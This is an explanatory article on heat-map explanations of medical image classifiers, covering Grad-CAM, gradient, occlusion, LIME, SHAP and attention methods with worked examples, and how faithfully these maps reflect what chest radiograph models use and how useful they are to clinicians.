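# Heat-map explanations of medical image classifiers and their usefulness to clinicians

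## What a heat map on a medical image is for

A heat map, or saliency map, is a coloured overlay on a medical image that shows how much each part of the image contributed to a classification program's output. For example, given a chest radiograph of a patient with fever and a cough, a program might return "pneumonia, 0.82" and show a red patch, fading through yellow into blue, over the lower part of one lung. The number and the patch come from different calculations, but most people would take them together to mean that the patient has pneumonia, that it is in the red area, and that the program based its number on that area. The patch can correctly mark the pneumonia without showing what the number was based on, or show what the number was based on without correctly marking the pneumonia.

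### From the image to the flag

The program is a classifier. Its input is the image as a grid of brightness values, usually reduced to a fixed size, and its output is one number for each finding it covers. In between lie many layers of arithmetic. A convolutional network, the older of the two common designs, slides small filters over the image; a vision transformer cuts the image into patches and compares the patches with one another. For each finding the last layer yields a class score (also called the logit), which can be any number, positive or negative. Where a program handles several findings at once, as most chest radiograph programs do, a standard formula usually squeezes each class score *s* into a probability *p* between 0 and 1:

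p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

A class score of 0 gives 0.50, and a class score of 1.5 gives the 0.82 of the example.

Someone has to choose the threshold, the probability above which a finding is flagged as positive. Manufacturers choose different thresholds. In *Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system*, Basar, Seker and colleagues (2026) tested hChestXR, a product on the European market that flags a finding at 0.50 or above. The manual of JF CXR-1, Chinese software for tuberculosis, sets the threshold for further tests at 0.35, according to *AI-Powered Chest X-Ray for Diagnosing Pulmonary Tuberculosis*. A lower threshold catches more disease but raises more false alarms, so the choice is a clinical one. A probability of 0.82 does not measure how far to trust the answer. According to Durak, Akinci D'Antonoli and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable artificial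 intelligence in medical imaging*, the probability expresses how strongly the model favours a prediction, and a model can strongly favour a wrong one.

The classifier calculates probabilities without producing a reason for them. During training, an algorithm adjusts millions of weights until the probabilities come close to the labels on the training images. These labels give a diagnosis, such as "pneumonia", without the evidence for it, such as a white area behind the heart. The algorithm can therefore use anything in the image that correlates with the label. The numbers in the middle layers have no names that a radiologist would recognise. Durak and colleagues compare the classifier's output to a pathology report containing only the word "malignant" and a confidence of 94%, which few clinicians would accept as a basis for treatment.

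Heat maps are meant to extract more information from a classifier's calculation after it has finished. An attribution method assigns a number to each part of the image, and the heat map displays those numbers. The most widely used method in medical imaging is Grad-CAM, which weights a convolutional network's late feature maps by their effect on the class score.

### Four jobs for one picture

People want different things from a heat map and often do not separate them. *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong, 2026) reports interviews with 11 radiologists who use chest radiograph software every day and 10 specialists who develop medical imaging AI. One radiologist said that when the software flags something she had not seen, she looks at that spot again. One of the developers said, "Heatmap shows what the AI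 is looking at." The radiologist uses the output to find a place in the chest to check, while the developer makes a claim about what happens inside the program, which is much harder to establish.

A heat map that shows where an abnormality is would be useful even to someone with no interest in how the classifier works. Labelling a whole image takes much less work than outlining a lesion, so a map that accurately marked the lesion would provide its location with almost no extra work. Researchers test this ability, called localization, by having experts outline the abnormality and checking whether the hot area coincides with the outline. A common score is the hit rate, the share of findings for which the hottest point falls inside the outline. A map can have a good hit rate without being a correct account of how the classifier works.

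Saying that a heat map shows what the model used is a causal claim about the model. Experts' outlines of the pneumonia cannot test this claim, because the experts don't know what the model computed. Testing it requires changing the image or the model, for instance by covering the red area to see whether the probability falls, or by scrambling the model's weights to see whether the map changes.

Heat maps are also meant to warn clinicians when a prediction is wrong. A map might highlight the shoulder or a line of text, for example, which should lead the clinician to discount the flag. This works only if maps of wrong predictions look different from maps of right ones, and if clinicians notice the difference and act on it. But some errors can produce sensible-looking maps. If the classifier mistakes an old scar for pneumonia, an accurate map will highlight the scar. Only experiments that include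 wrong predictions can test whether maps work as warnings.

Finally, developers use heat maps to look for faults in a model before it is used on patients. They usually look for shortcuts, which are features that accompany the diagnosis in the training images but aren't signs of the disease. Durak and colleagues list several published examples: pneumonia and COVID-19 models that relied on signs of portable imaging or of a particular institution's equipment, and pneumothorax (collapsed lung) models that relied on the chest drain used to treat the condition. A developer can go through hundreds of maps, form a suspicion, and then check it by editing images or retraining the network, whereas a clinician has one patient and little time. A method too erratic to trust on a single radiograph might therefore still be useful in an audit. Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues (2026), who work at the US Food and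 Drug Administration (FDA) but write in their own name, make a similar distinction in *Evaluating Explainability*: developers want explanations in order to debug or improve a model, while end users want to know whether to rely on its output.

A heat map that works for one of these purposes often doesn't work for the others. For example, a map that highlights a chest drain doesn't help a clinician find the edge of a collapsed lung, but it does help a developer notice that the classifier may be relying on the drain to detect the collapse.

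### Plausible maps and faithful maps

Plausibility is how sensible a heat map looks to a clinician. When a model flags pneumonia, for example, a plausible map highlights the part of the lung where a radiologist would expect to see the disease. Faithfulness, which Lago and colleagues call fidelity, is how accurately the map shows what the model's output depends on.

In the case of the patient with the cough, the classifier might have learned to rely on a marker in the corner of the image, because one hospital with many pneumonia cases printed it on its radiographs. Covering the marker would then lower the probability from 0.82 to 0.20, while covering the white area in the lung would barely change it. A heat map with its red patch on the marker would be faithful, because it shows what the classifier uses, but implausible, because a radiologist would call it nonsense. A map with its red patch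 on the white area would be plausible but unfaithful. A rule that responds mainly to edges and dense regions would produce such a map whatever the network had learned.

Durak and colleagues think the plausible but unfaithful map is the more worrying of the two, because nobody can tell it by eye from a map that is both plausible and faithful. That seems right, and it means that clinicians can judge a map's plausibility at a glance but can't tell from the screen whether it is faithful, which it must be to count as an explanation.

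The distinction also affects how to test a method. Lago and colleagues propose checking first that the maps stay stable under small changes to the image, then checking plausibility, then fidelity, and only then asking medical professionals to try the method on a clinical task. This order saves clinicians' time, as intended. But applied mechanically, it could reject a method that faithfully exposes a bad model, because the model's flaws would make the maps implausible. Lago and colleagues recognize the underlying problem, giving the example of a classifier that separates sick from healthy patients by the patient information in the background. They recommend evaluating plausibility and fidelity independently.

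### Heat maps and the output of detectors

Clinicians often see images on which a detection program has drawn boxes around suspected lesions, or a segmentation program has outlined them or filled them with colour. These marks resemble a classifier's heat map, but they are predictions of where the lesions are. Developers normally train such programs on images in which experts have already marked the lesions, so a wrong box or outline counts as an error. A heat map comes from a separate rule applied after training, so the training of an ordinary classifier never penalises a red patch in the wrong place.

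The study of hChestXR tested whether the software located findings correctly as well as whether it detected them. The software gives a yes or no for each of seven findings and draws at least one box for every yes. Basar and colleagues compared its output with CT scans and paired radiographs from 940 patients at four hospitals in Turkey and Bulgaria. They counted a yes as correct only if a box for that finding lay on an abnormality that the CT confirmed and that was visible on the radiograph. A yes for the right disease in the wrong place counted as a false positive. Few evaluations of classifiers apply so strict a rule, because an ordinary classifier doesn't output a location.

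Many commercial products call their overlay a heat map, which further blurs the distinction between locating disease and explaining a result. *Deep learning for pediatric chest x-ray diagnosis* describes Lunit INSIGHT CXR, a widely studied Korean product, as showing the location of a finding on a heat map or greyscale map, together with a score from 0 to 100. *Artificial Intelligence-Based Automated Detection of Chest X-ray Abnormalities* reports that the product's network has ten channels in its final layer, one for each abnormality. This arrangement would allow the software to draw a map directly from the network's output. JF CXR-1 has a dedicated branch that computes a score for each location and renders the scores as colours. The colours in these products may show where disease is likely, rather than which areas counted towards the result.

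*Beyond accuracy* explains that CAD4TB, a Dutch tuberculosis program, first marks out the lungs and then shows colour only inside them, with the colour denoting probability. The map therefore cannot reveal that the program relied on a marker in the corner of the image. Confining the colour to the lungs also makes the map look more plausible. An experiment with such an overlay is evidence about that overlay, not about Grad-CAM.

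### How researchers measure performance, and on which images

Most studies of classifiers report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the probability that the program gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with the disease than to a randomly chosen patient without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The measure works for anything that ranks cases, including a radiologist's rating of suspicion.

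A hospital cannot tell from the AUROC how a program will perform at the threshold the hospital uses, because the AUROC covers all thresholds at once. It needs the sensitivity, which is the share of patients with the finding whom the program flags, and the specificity, which is the share of patients without the finding whom it does not flag. At its default threshold, hChestXR had a sensitivity of 84% for pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) and 64% for atelectasis (partial collapse of lung tissue). Basar and colleagues could not calculate an AUROC because they had only the yes-or-no answers.

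A reader study measures clinicians' performance rather than the program's, by comparing how they interpret a fixed set of cases under different conditions, such as with and without AI. *Impact of AI Assistance in Pneumothorax Detection on Chest Radiographs* had 18 readers in six groups of three, ranging from board-certified radiologists to radiographers with less than a year's experience. The Lunit software they used marks the suspicious area, names the abnormality, and shows a heat map with a percentage. Comparing results with and without AI therefore measures the combined effect of these outputs. To isolate the heat map's contribution, a study needs another condition in which readers get the AI's answer without the map, and many reader studies lack this condition.

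Three public collections of chest radiographs supply much of the material for experiments on heat maps:

- ChestX-ray14, from the US National Institutes of Health, holds 112,120 frontal images from 30,805 patients. Software extracted the labels for 14 findings from the written reports, and fewer than a thousand of the images carry hand-drawn boxes.
- CheXpert, from Stanford, is larger, with 224,316 images from 65,240 patients. Its training labels also come from reports by way of software, but radiologists labelled the smaller validation and test sets directly, and others later outlined findings on them.
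- VinDr-CXR has only 18,000 images, from two hospitals in Hanoi. Radiologists labelled all of them by hand and drew boxes around local abnormalities. Three radiologists read each training image, and five agreed on the labels for each test image.

Labels taken from reports are somewhat noisy but good enough to train a classifier. They cannot be used to check a heat map, because they record whether a finding is present and not where it is. Localization studies therefore depend on the much smaller datasets that mark findings with boxes or outlines.

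### How common heat maps are

Most imaging models in research still come without any explanation, and heat maps are the main type among those that have one. Durak and colleagues cite a systematic review of diagnostic accuracy studies published between January 2016 and January 2021, in which 179 of 490 radiology studies using deep learning included some explanation method. Only one of the 179 formally measured the quality of its explanations. Newer reviews of single fields find similar or lower shares. Explanations appeared in 40 of 213 studies in *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis*, and in 47 of 127 in *A scoping review of AI in the classification of oral cancer*, where 31 of the 47 used Grad-CAM.

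Grad-CAM has a similar lead in reviews that cover only research on explanation. It accounts for 36 of the 76 method uses counted in *Explainable artificial intelligence in dental imaging*, and Grad-CAM or a related method appears in 21 of the 32 studies in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for 3D Medical Imaging*. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) collected 51 studies in which clinicians judged the explanations, and 37 of them used attribution methods.

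Lunit INSIGHT CXR, JF CXR-1 and CAD4TB all display heat maps, so heat maps have certainly reached clinics, but their share of the product market is less clear. *Can Artificial Intelligence Really Help?* reports that the FDA had authorised 1,524 AI tools by 1 July 2026, 1,164 of them for radiology. These totals do not separate tools with a heat map from tools with boxes or no overlay.

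## How a heat map is computed and drawn

Making a heat map takes two stages. An attribution method first computes the numbers for one image and one finding, and drawing software then turns them into colours and lays them over the radiograph. Neither stage changes the classifier or its output. For the patient with the cough, a different attribution method or colour scale could produce a quite different picture while the probability stayed at 0.82.

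### Gradients

Suppose a class score were simply a weighted sum of the brightness of every pixel:

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

Here x₁ is the brightness of the first pixel, w₁ is its weight, and b is a constant. A developer could read off from the weights which pixels matter. A deep network has no such list, because the effect of each pixel depends on the others. For very small changes to one particular image, however, the network behaves almost like a weighted sum. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used this to draw saliency maps for photographs. Their map gives each pixel *i* the size of its gradient, which is the rate at which the class score changes as the pixel gets brighter:

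M(i) = |∂s/∂x(i)|

The calculation takes a single backward pass through the network. Training also uses backward passes, to adjust the weights, but here the weights stay fixed and the pass continues back to the pixels.

A gradient map shows which pixels need the least change to move the score the most. This is different from how much each pixel contributed to the score. In the weighted sum, the first pixel contributes w₁x₁, but its gradient is only w₁. The difference becomes serious when the output stops responding to further evidence. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give an example with a single input, which can stand for one pixel. The output rises with the pixel's brightness until the brightness reaches 1, and then stays at 1 however bright the pixel gets:

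f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x)

Suppose a model's output is 1 when a pixel has a brightness of 2, and would be 0 if the pixel were black. The pixel accounts for the entire output, but making it slightly brighter or darker changes nothing, so its gradient is 0 and a gradient-based heat map leaves it blank. The same could happen on a radiograph with pneumonia so extensive that no small change affects the score.

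Gradient maps also tend to look speckled. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, suggest a reason. They added noise to a photograph, too faint for a person to see, and found that the gradient at a single pixel swung widely while the classification stayed correct. Their remedy is to make *n* noisy copies of the image, compute a gradient map M for each copy, and average the maps:

SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) × [M(x + noise₁) + … + M(x + noiseₙ)]

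SmoothGrad averages the maps computed from noisy copies of an image. Noise of 10% to 20% of the brightness range gave the best-looking maps, and using more than 50 copies made little visible difference. The same averaging works with other gradient-based methods, so *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) treats SmoothGrad as an extension of them rather than a separate method.

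Smoothed maps look more sensible but are not necessarily more faithful. Smilkov and colleagues judged the maps by eye and acknowledged that the speckles might reflect what the network does. The added noise can also push pixels outside the valid brightness range. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, describes keeping the noisy copies within that range. *AdaptGrad* (2024) attributes up to 12.6% of the speckle that survives smoothing to out-of-range values.

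Sundararajan and colleagues designed another method, Integrated Gradients, to deal with outputs that have levelled off. It starts from a baseline image, usually a completely black one, and brightens it step by step until it becomes the patient's image. At each step it computes the gradient. It then averages the gradients for each pixel and multiplies the average by that pixel's total change in brightness:

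IG(i) = (x(i) − x′(i)) × ∫₀¹ [∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂x(i)] dα

Here x′ is the baseline, F is the network's output, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the patient's image. In the one-pixel example, the brightness goes from 0 to 2. The gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so it averages 0.5. Multiplying by 2 gives 1, the full output. In practice, 20 to 300 steps are enough.

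The attributions always add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. If a classifier gives the black image a probability of 0.02, the attributions for the patient with the cough add up to 0.80. An Integrated Gradients map therefore divides up the difference in output between this image and the baseline, so its meaning depends on which baseline is used. With a black baseline, any black pixel in the image gets an attribution of exactly 0, whatever the network does with it. Smilkov and colleagues describe the same problem for maps multiplied by the image, which could never highlight a black ball on a white background. This is a particular problem for radiographs because air looks dark on them. A pneumothorax is air between the lung and the chest wall, so the method understates the importance of the area that shows the disease.

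Completeness does not single out one correct map either. The baseline could turn into the patient's image by another route, with some pixels brightening before others, and *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) notes that completeness holds for every such route. Sundararajan and colleagues argued that the straight route was special because it alone gives equal credit to pixels with interchangeable roles. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that later work found counterexamples to their uniqueness claims, and proves that other sets of conditions do single the method out. These conditions are about dividing credit fairly, so a map that meets all of them may still not be useful to a radiologist.

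### Class activation maps

The methods most common in medical imaging start from the network's late layers instead of its pixels. Each filter in the last convolutional layer produces a feature map, a small grid of numbers that records how strongly the filter responded at each place. In many networks the remaining steps are simple. The network averages each feature map over the grid, multiplies the average by a weight for the finding, adds up the results, and adds a constant called the bias:

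s = Σₖ wₖ × average(Aₖ) + b

Aₖ is the *k*th feature map and wₖ is its weight. The averaging discards the positions. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, realised that multiplying by the weights before averaging keeps them. At the cell in row *u* and column *v*, the class activation map is

M(u, v) = Σₖ wₖAₖ(u, v)

A small example shows how this works. Suppose the network has only two feature maps, each on a grid of two rows and two columns. In the notation below, a semicolon separates the top row from the bottom row:

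A₁ = [4, 0; 0, 0] and A₂ = [0, 2; 0, 2]

The weights for pneumonia are 1.5 and −0.5, and the bias is −1. The first filter responds to something in the top left cell that counts towards pneumonia. The second responds to something in both right-hand cells that counts against it.

Each feature map has an average of 1, so the class score is 1.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 1 − 1 = 0, and the probability is 0.50. For the class activation map, the top left cell is 1.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 0 = 6, and each right-hand cell is 1.5 × 0 − 0.5 × 2 = −1. The whole map is

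M = [6, −1; 0, −1]

Its cells add up to 4. The class score minus the bias is 0 − (−1) = 1, and there are 4 cells, which also gives 4. This is no coincidence. For any network that ends in averaging and a weighted sum,

sum of the map = number of cells × (s − b)

Zhou and colleagues derived a simpler version, in which the map adds up to the score itself, by setting the bias to 0 and using sums instead of averages. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) give the general version in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* and conclude that the map rearranges the evidence in the score and is not an independent measurement.

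In a network of this kind, the probability and the heat map come from the same feature maps and the same weights, so a strong response in the feature maps raises the probability and also makes the map hotter. When a clinician sees a probability of 0.82 and a red patch over the lung, the patch adds the location. It cannot confirm that the probability is right, as a second test or a second reader could, even though the two appear to support each other.

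### Grad-CAM

Class activation maps need a network that ends in averaging and a weighted sum. To use them on other networks, Zhou and colleagues had to replace the last layers and retrain, which in most cases cost 1 to 2 percentage points of classification accuracy. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, removed this requirement by taking the weights from gradients. They calculate how fast the class score rises as each cell of a feature map increases, and average this over the *N* cells of the grid:

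αₖ = (1/N) × Σ ∂s/∂Aₖ(u, v)

Grad-CAM then adds up the feature maps with these weights, and sets every negative result to zero:

L(u, v) = max(0, Σₖ αₖAₖ(u, v))

In the example, raising any cell of A₁ by 1 raises its average by a quarter, so α₁ is 1.5/4 = 0.375. Likewise, α₂ is −0.125. The weighted sum is [1.5, −0.25; 0, −0.25], which is the class activation map divided by 4. Setting the negative cells to zero leaves [1.5, 0; 0, 0]. Chapagai and colleagues checked the equivalence on eight radiographs using DenseNet-121, a convolutional network common in chest radiograph research. The two calculations differed by at most 0.000015, compared with a peak value of 31.25.

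A Grad-CAM map shows where the network found patterns that raise the class score. The weights are essential to this. In a photograph of a car in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013), the strongest feature map responded to lettering on the car, but the classifier's output was most sensitive to the wheel. A map of the strongest responses alone would have highlighted the lettering. In networks with more complicated final layers, Grad-CAM's weights are approximations that hold only near the current image, and the values of the map's cells no longer have to sum to any particular quantity.

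Selvaraju and colleagues dropped the negative cells because these probably belonged to other categories, and because maps that kept them were worse at locating objects. That makes sense for a photograph of a cat and a dog, where evidence against "cat" is often just the dog. It is less obviously right for a radiograph, because a pattern that lowers the pneumonia score might usually go with heart failure, and a radiologist deciding between the two would want to know where it was. Selvaraju and colleagues also describe a version that reverses the sign of the gradients to map the evidence against a class. In the example, it would highlight the two right-hand cells.

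### Different probabilities, same picture

Before colouring the map, software usually divides each value by the map's highest value, so the hottest cell is always 1 and red. Changing the example's feature maps while keeping its weights and bias shows this effect.

| Patient | Class score | Probability | Class activation map | Grad-CAM, scaled to its own maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0 | 0.50 | [6, −1; 0, −1] | [1, 0; 0, 0] |
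| Both feature maps doubled | 1 | 0.73 | [12, −2; 0, −2] | [1, 0; 0, 0] |
| Both feature maps cut to a tenth | −0.9 | 0.29 | [0.6, −0.1; 0, −0.1] | [1, 0; 0, 0] |
| Only the second feature map changed, to six times its strength | −2.5 | 0.08 | [6, −6; 0, −6] | [1, 0; 0, 0] |

All four patients get the same heat map, with a red top left corner and three blue cells. A program with a threshold of 0.50 would flag pneumonia in the first two patients but not in the other two.

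The second and third patients differ from the first only in the strength of the evidence, and dividing by the maximum removes even a twentyfold difference between them. A red patch therefore marks the strongest evidence in that image, which could still be very weak.

The fourth patient's heat map loses information at an earlier step. The right side of the image counted against pneumonia strongly enough to lower the network's probability to 0.08, but Grad-CAM sets those cells to zero. The bottom left cell is also zero, although it counted neither for nor against pneumonia. Both areas appear blue on the screen, so a viewer cannot tell evidence against the diagnosis from no evidence.

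All these maps also omit the bias. If training had produced a bias of −3 instead of −1, the first patient's probability would be 0.12 instead of 0.50, but even the unscaled class activation map would be the same. A reader therefore cannot tell the model's confidence from the picture and has to get it from the number beside it.

Selvaraju and colleagues imperceptibly altered a photograph of a dog and a cat so that the network gave "airliner" a probability above 0.9999. The probability of "boxer", the dog's breed, fell from 0.40 to about 10⁻²⁰, yet Grad-CAM's map for "boxer" still marked the dog. They present this as robustness, which is accurate if the goal is to find the dog. But it also means that Grad-CAM can produce a clear, well-placed heat map for a diagnosis to which the network has given almost no probability.

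Scaling every map by the same fixed value would keep differences in strength between maps visible. The tuberculosis program CAD4TB does something similar, since its colours denote probability. A fixed scale is harder to choose for Grad-CAM, because its values have no natural unit and their typical size varies between networks.

### Covering parts of the image

Another way to find out which parts of an image affect the classifier's output is to hide part of the image and run the classifier again. Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square over photographs and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. In a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, covering the dog's face sharply lowered the probability of "pomeranian" and changed the network's top answer to "tennis ball". This method, called occlusion, needs no access to the network's internals, so it works for any classifier that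 returns a number.

An occlusion map shows how the output would change if a region were grey. It takes more computation than Grad-CAM, which needs one forward pass and part of a backward pass, because it runs the network once for each position of a grey square. On a 320-pixel image, a 32-pixel square has 100 positions if it moves by its own width each time, and 1,369 if it moves by 8 pixels. The result also depends on the square itself. A grey patch in the middle of a lung is unlike anything in the training images and might resemble a dense area. Sundararajan and colleagues raise this as a general difficulty with tests that alter pixels, since the score may drop only because the altered image is unlike those used in training.

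Hiding one region at a time can also miss evidence that appears twice. Suppose a patient has pneumonia in both lungs, and either lung alone is enough to produce the full output of 1. Covering one lung does not change the output, because the other is still visible. The occlusion map is therefore blank, even though the disease is responsible for the whole output.

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, hides many regions at once. It first divides the image into superpixels, which are irregular patches of similar brightness. It then makes many copies of the image with different random sets of superpixels hidden, runs the classifier on each copy, and fits a weighted sum that predicts the classifier's output based on which superpixels are visible. The weight of each superpixel becomes its value on the map. Chapagai and colleagues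 used 1,000 copies for each explanation and filled the hidden superpixels with zeros. A LIME map therefore shows the weights of a simple model that approximates the classifier near one image. Because superpixels follow visible edges, the map can look anatomically precise regardless of what the network has learned.

SHAP, from a 2017 paper by Lundberg and Lee, is based on the Shapley value, a rule from economics for dividing a joint result among those who contributed to it. The calculation starts with every region hidden, reveals them one at a time, and credits each region with the resulting change in output. A region's final share is its average credit over every possible order. In the patient with pneumonia in both lungs, whichever lung appears first gets all the credit, so each gets 0.5 on average, and the map shows both.

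There is more than one reasonable way to divide credit fairly, though. In an example from Sundararajan and colleagues, the output equals the smaller of two inputs. Both inputs are 0 at the baseline, and they are 1 and 3 in the image. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the first input, because it is the smaller one all along the straight route from the baseline to the image. The Shapley value gives each input half, because neither can raise the output while the other is still at 0. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice somewhat subjective. Both calculations are correct, so two heat maps can differ without either containing an error.

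Going through every order is impossible for a real image. Ten regions already have 3,628,800 orders, and even a small image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 pixels to arrange. Programs therefore use approximations. Chapagai and colleagues computed their SHAP maps with expected gradients, which works much like Integrated Gradients but takes its baselines from a set of other images, here the radiographs of 50 other patients. Their maps show what raises a patient's score compared with those 50 patients. Because LIME and SHAP still required a lot of computation, they ran both on at most 500 radiographs per site, but ran Grad-CAM on all of them.

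### Attention maps for vision transformers

A vision transformer represents each patch of the image as a list of numbers. Every layer updates each list with a weighted mixture of the other patches' lists. The weights, called attention, add up to 1 for each list. Many vision transformers also have an extra list that summarizes the whole image, and the last layer computes the class scores from it. The simplest attention map shows the weight of each patch in updating this summary, placed at the patch's position in the image.

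An attention map shows which patches the summary drew on in one layer, but not what the network did with the information. Since one summary serves every finding, the map is the same for pneumonia, pneumothorax and an enlarged heart. A single layer's weights also miss the mixing in earlier layers, which adds information from elsewhere in the image to each patch's list. *xAI-CV* (Nguyen, Pham and Vo, 2025) describes a technique called attention rollout, which combines the attention from all the layers to account for this mixing. It also describes a later method by Chefer, Gur and Wolf, who argued that attention alone can mislead and combined it with gradients, which make the map specific to one finding.

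Grad-CAM can also work on a transformer if the lists of numbers describing the patches replace the feature maps. Chapagai and colleagues used a transformer that divided each radiograph into a 20 by 20 grid of patches and described each patch by 768 numbers, which they treated as 768 feature maps on that grid. The identity between map and score does not apply here, because the class scores come from the summary and not from an average over the patches.

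Some developers trust attention more than Grad-CAM because the network uses the attention weights to produce its output. Ghulam, Mittal and Ukwatta (2026) give this reason for choosing attention in *Cross-modal triage network*. Their program sorts chest radiographs by urgency, using both the image and the referring doctor's short note. The note determines how much attention each of 64 image patches receives, and the 64 weights become the heat map. But a version given only the note agreed with the reference labels slightly better than the full program (0.940 against 0.934, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). A version given only the image reached 0.449. The attention weights add up to 1 however little the image affects the answer, so the heat map shows how the program divided its attention within the image, but not whether the note alone could have produced the same answer.

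### A coarse grid under a smooth overlay

The hot area on a Grad-CAM overlay usually has a soft, rounded outline, but it is computed on a much coarser grid. The DenseNet-121 that Chapagai and colleagues trained takes images of 320 by 320 pixels, and its last feature maps have 10 by 10 cells. Each cell is 32 pixels wide, or about 4 cm on a radiograph 43 cm across. A nodule 1 cm wide would fill about 4% of one cell.

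The size of the grid depends on the network. The table shows five grids and how large one cell of each would be on a 43 cm radiograph, although Zhou, Selvaraju and their colleagues worked with ordinary photographs.

| Network and map | Grid | Width of one cell at 43 cm |
|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet, class activation map (Zhou and colleagues) | 7 × 7 | 6.1 cm |
| Triage network, attention (Ghulam and colleagues) | 8 × 8 | 5.4 cm |
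| DenseNet-121, Grad-CAM (Chapagai and colleagues) | 10 × 10 | 4.3 cm |
| VGG, Grad-CAM (Selvaraju and colleagues) | 14 × 14 | 3.1 cm |
| Vision transformer, Grad-CAM (Chapagai and colleagues) | 20 × 20 | 2.2 cm |

Software hides the grid when it enlarges the map to the size of the image. It usually does this by bilinear interpolation, which gives each pixel a weighted average of the nearest cells. Halfway between a cell with the value 1 and a neighbour with the value 0, for example, the overlay shows 0.5, which doesn't correspond to anything in the network. Enlarging a 10 by 10 grid to 320 by 320 pixels produces about a thousand coloured pixels for every value from the network. If the software drew the cells as squares instead, a radiologist would see at once that the map can only indicate an area about 4 cm wide.

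Bilinear interpolation cannot locate the hottest point more precisely. It never produces a value above that of the highest cell, so the peak sits at the centre of one of the map's 100 cells. The corners of a cell are 3 cm from its centre, so a small nodule near a corner can lie about 3 cm from the peak even when the correct cell has the highest value.

Every convolutional layer combines neighbouring values, so by the last layer each cell's number depends on a much wider part of the image than the pixels beneath it. A hot cell at the base of the lung could get some of its value from the edge of the heart beside it. The cells are positions in the last layer and match regions of the patient's chest only roughly.

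Developers can get a finer grid by changing the network or by combining maps from several layers. Zhou and colleagues replaced several late layers of GoogLeNet with a new one, which changed the grid from 7 by 7 to 14 by 14. The error in locating objects fell from 49% to 43%, but the share of photographs whose top label was wrong rose from 31.9% to 35.0%. LayerCAM leaves the network as it is and combines maps from deep layers with maps from earlier ones, which have finer grids. Nguyen and colleagues describe the result as both sharp and accurately placed.

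Fine detail in a heat map can also come from the method or the image itself rather than from the evidence for the diagnosis. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the coarse map by a pixel-level map from guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method that discards negative values on the way back through the network. The product shows details such as the stripes of a cat. But Selvaraju and colleagues found that guided backpropagation maps for "cat" and "dog" were nearly identical, so the multiplication adds crisp outlines that are much the same for any class. Multiplying a gradient map by the image has a similar effect. Smilkov and colleagues warn that an edge in the photograph can then appear in the heat map even if the gradients contain no edge. On a chest radiograph, ribs and the border of the heart could easily appear in a map this way.

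### Colour, transparency and cut-offs

To turn a map's values into colours, the software has to set which values get the strongest colour. In gradient maps, a few pixels often have far higher values than the rest, so a map scaled to its maximum looks almost entirely black. Smilkov and colleagues found that capping the values at the 99th percentile was enough to fix this. On a 320 × 320 pixel image, the cap gives the top 1,024 pixels the same colour, however much they differ. Chapagai and colleagues set the range from the 1st percentile to the 99.5th for the maps printed in their paper. Some software stretches the colour scale between the map's lowest and highest values, so even a nearly uniform map, with values between 0.010 and 0.012, gets a red peak and a blue background.

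Whoever draws the map must also decide how to show negative values. Simonyan and colleagues ignored the sign of the gradient, so a pixel that would raise the score if brightened looks the same as one that would lower it. Smilkov and colleagues found that this gave clearer maps for pictures of everyday objects, since a ball can be lighter or darker than its background. For handwritten digits, which are always white on black in their data, they considered positive values meaningful by themselves. Radiographs are more like the digits, because brightness reflects how much radiation the tissue stopped. Using one colour for positive values and another for negative ones would preserve the distinction and, in a class activation map, also show the evidence against a finding.

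Colors can have different meanings even within a single figure. In the figure that introduces Grad-CAM, evidence for the class is red in the Grad-CAM panels and blue in the occlusion panels. This is because an occlusion map usually plots the probability of the class that remains when a region is hidden, which is lowest where the region matters most. A clinician used to one convention would mistake the most important regions for the least important in a map that uses the other.

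Rainbow scales, which run from blue through green and yellow to red, add borders that are not in the data. Values that fall smoothly from a peak look like a red core inside a yellow ring. The edge of the core only marks the value at which the scale changes colour, but a viewer may mistake it for the edge of a lesion. On a scale from transparent to one solid colour, the same values look like a gradual fade.

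Changing a heat map's colours cannot correct a map that highlights the wrong place. Ghulam and colleagues had a radiologist grade 116 attention maps, and 54% were judged acceptably located. After the clinician commented on readability, they redrew 12 of the maps in Jet, a high-contrast rainbow scale. The radiologist found a third of these acceptable and 42% poor or wrong. With only 12 maps, chosen for the purpose, this is weak evidence about Jet itself, but it does not suggest that contrast had been the problem. Experiments on how colouring affects readers' accuracy come later, with the other reader studies.

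Transparency determines how much of the radiograph remains visible. The software usually mixes the two layers:

displayed pixel = (1 − t) × radiograph + t × colour

where *t* is the opacity of the overlay. At an opacity of 0.5, the contrast of the radiograph underneath falls by half. A faint shadow 10 grey levels brighter than the surrounding lung is then only 5 levels brighter, and it has a strong colour on top. The overlay thus makes the suspicious area harder to examine at the moment it draws attention to it, unless the reader can switch it off. If *t* is the same everywhere, the rest of the lung also gets a blue tint. Making the opacity depend on the value of the map leaves cold areas clear, but then untouched parts of the radiograph can look as though the program had checked them and found them normal.

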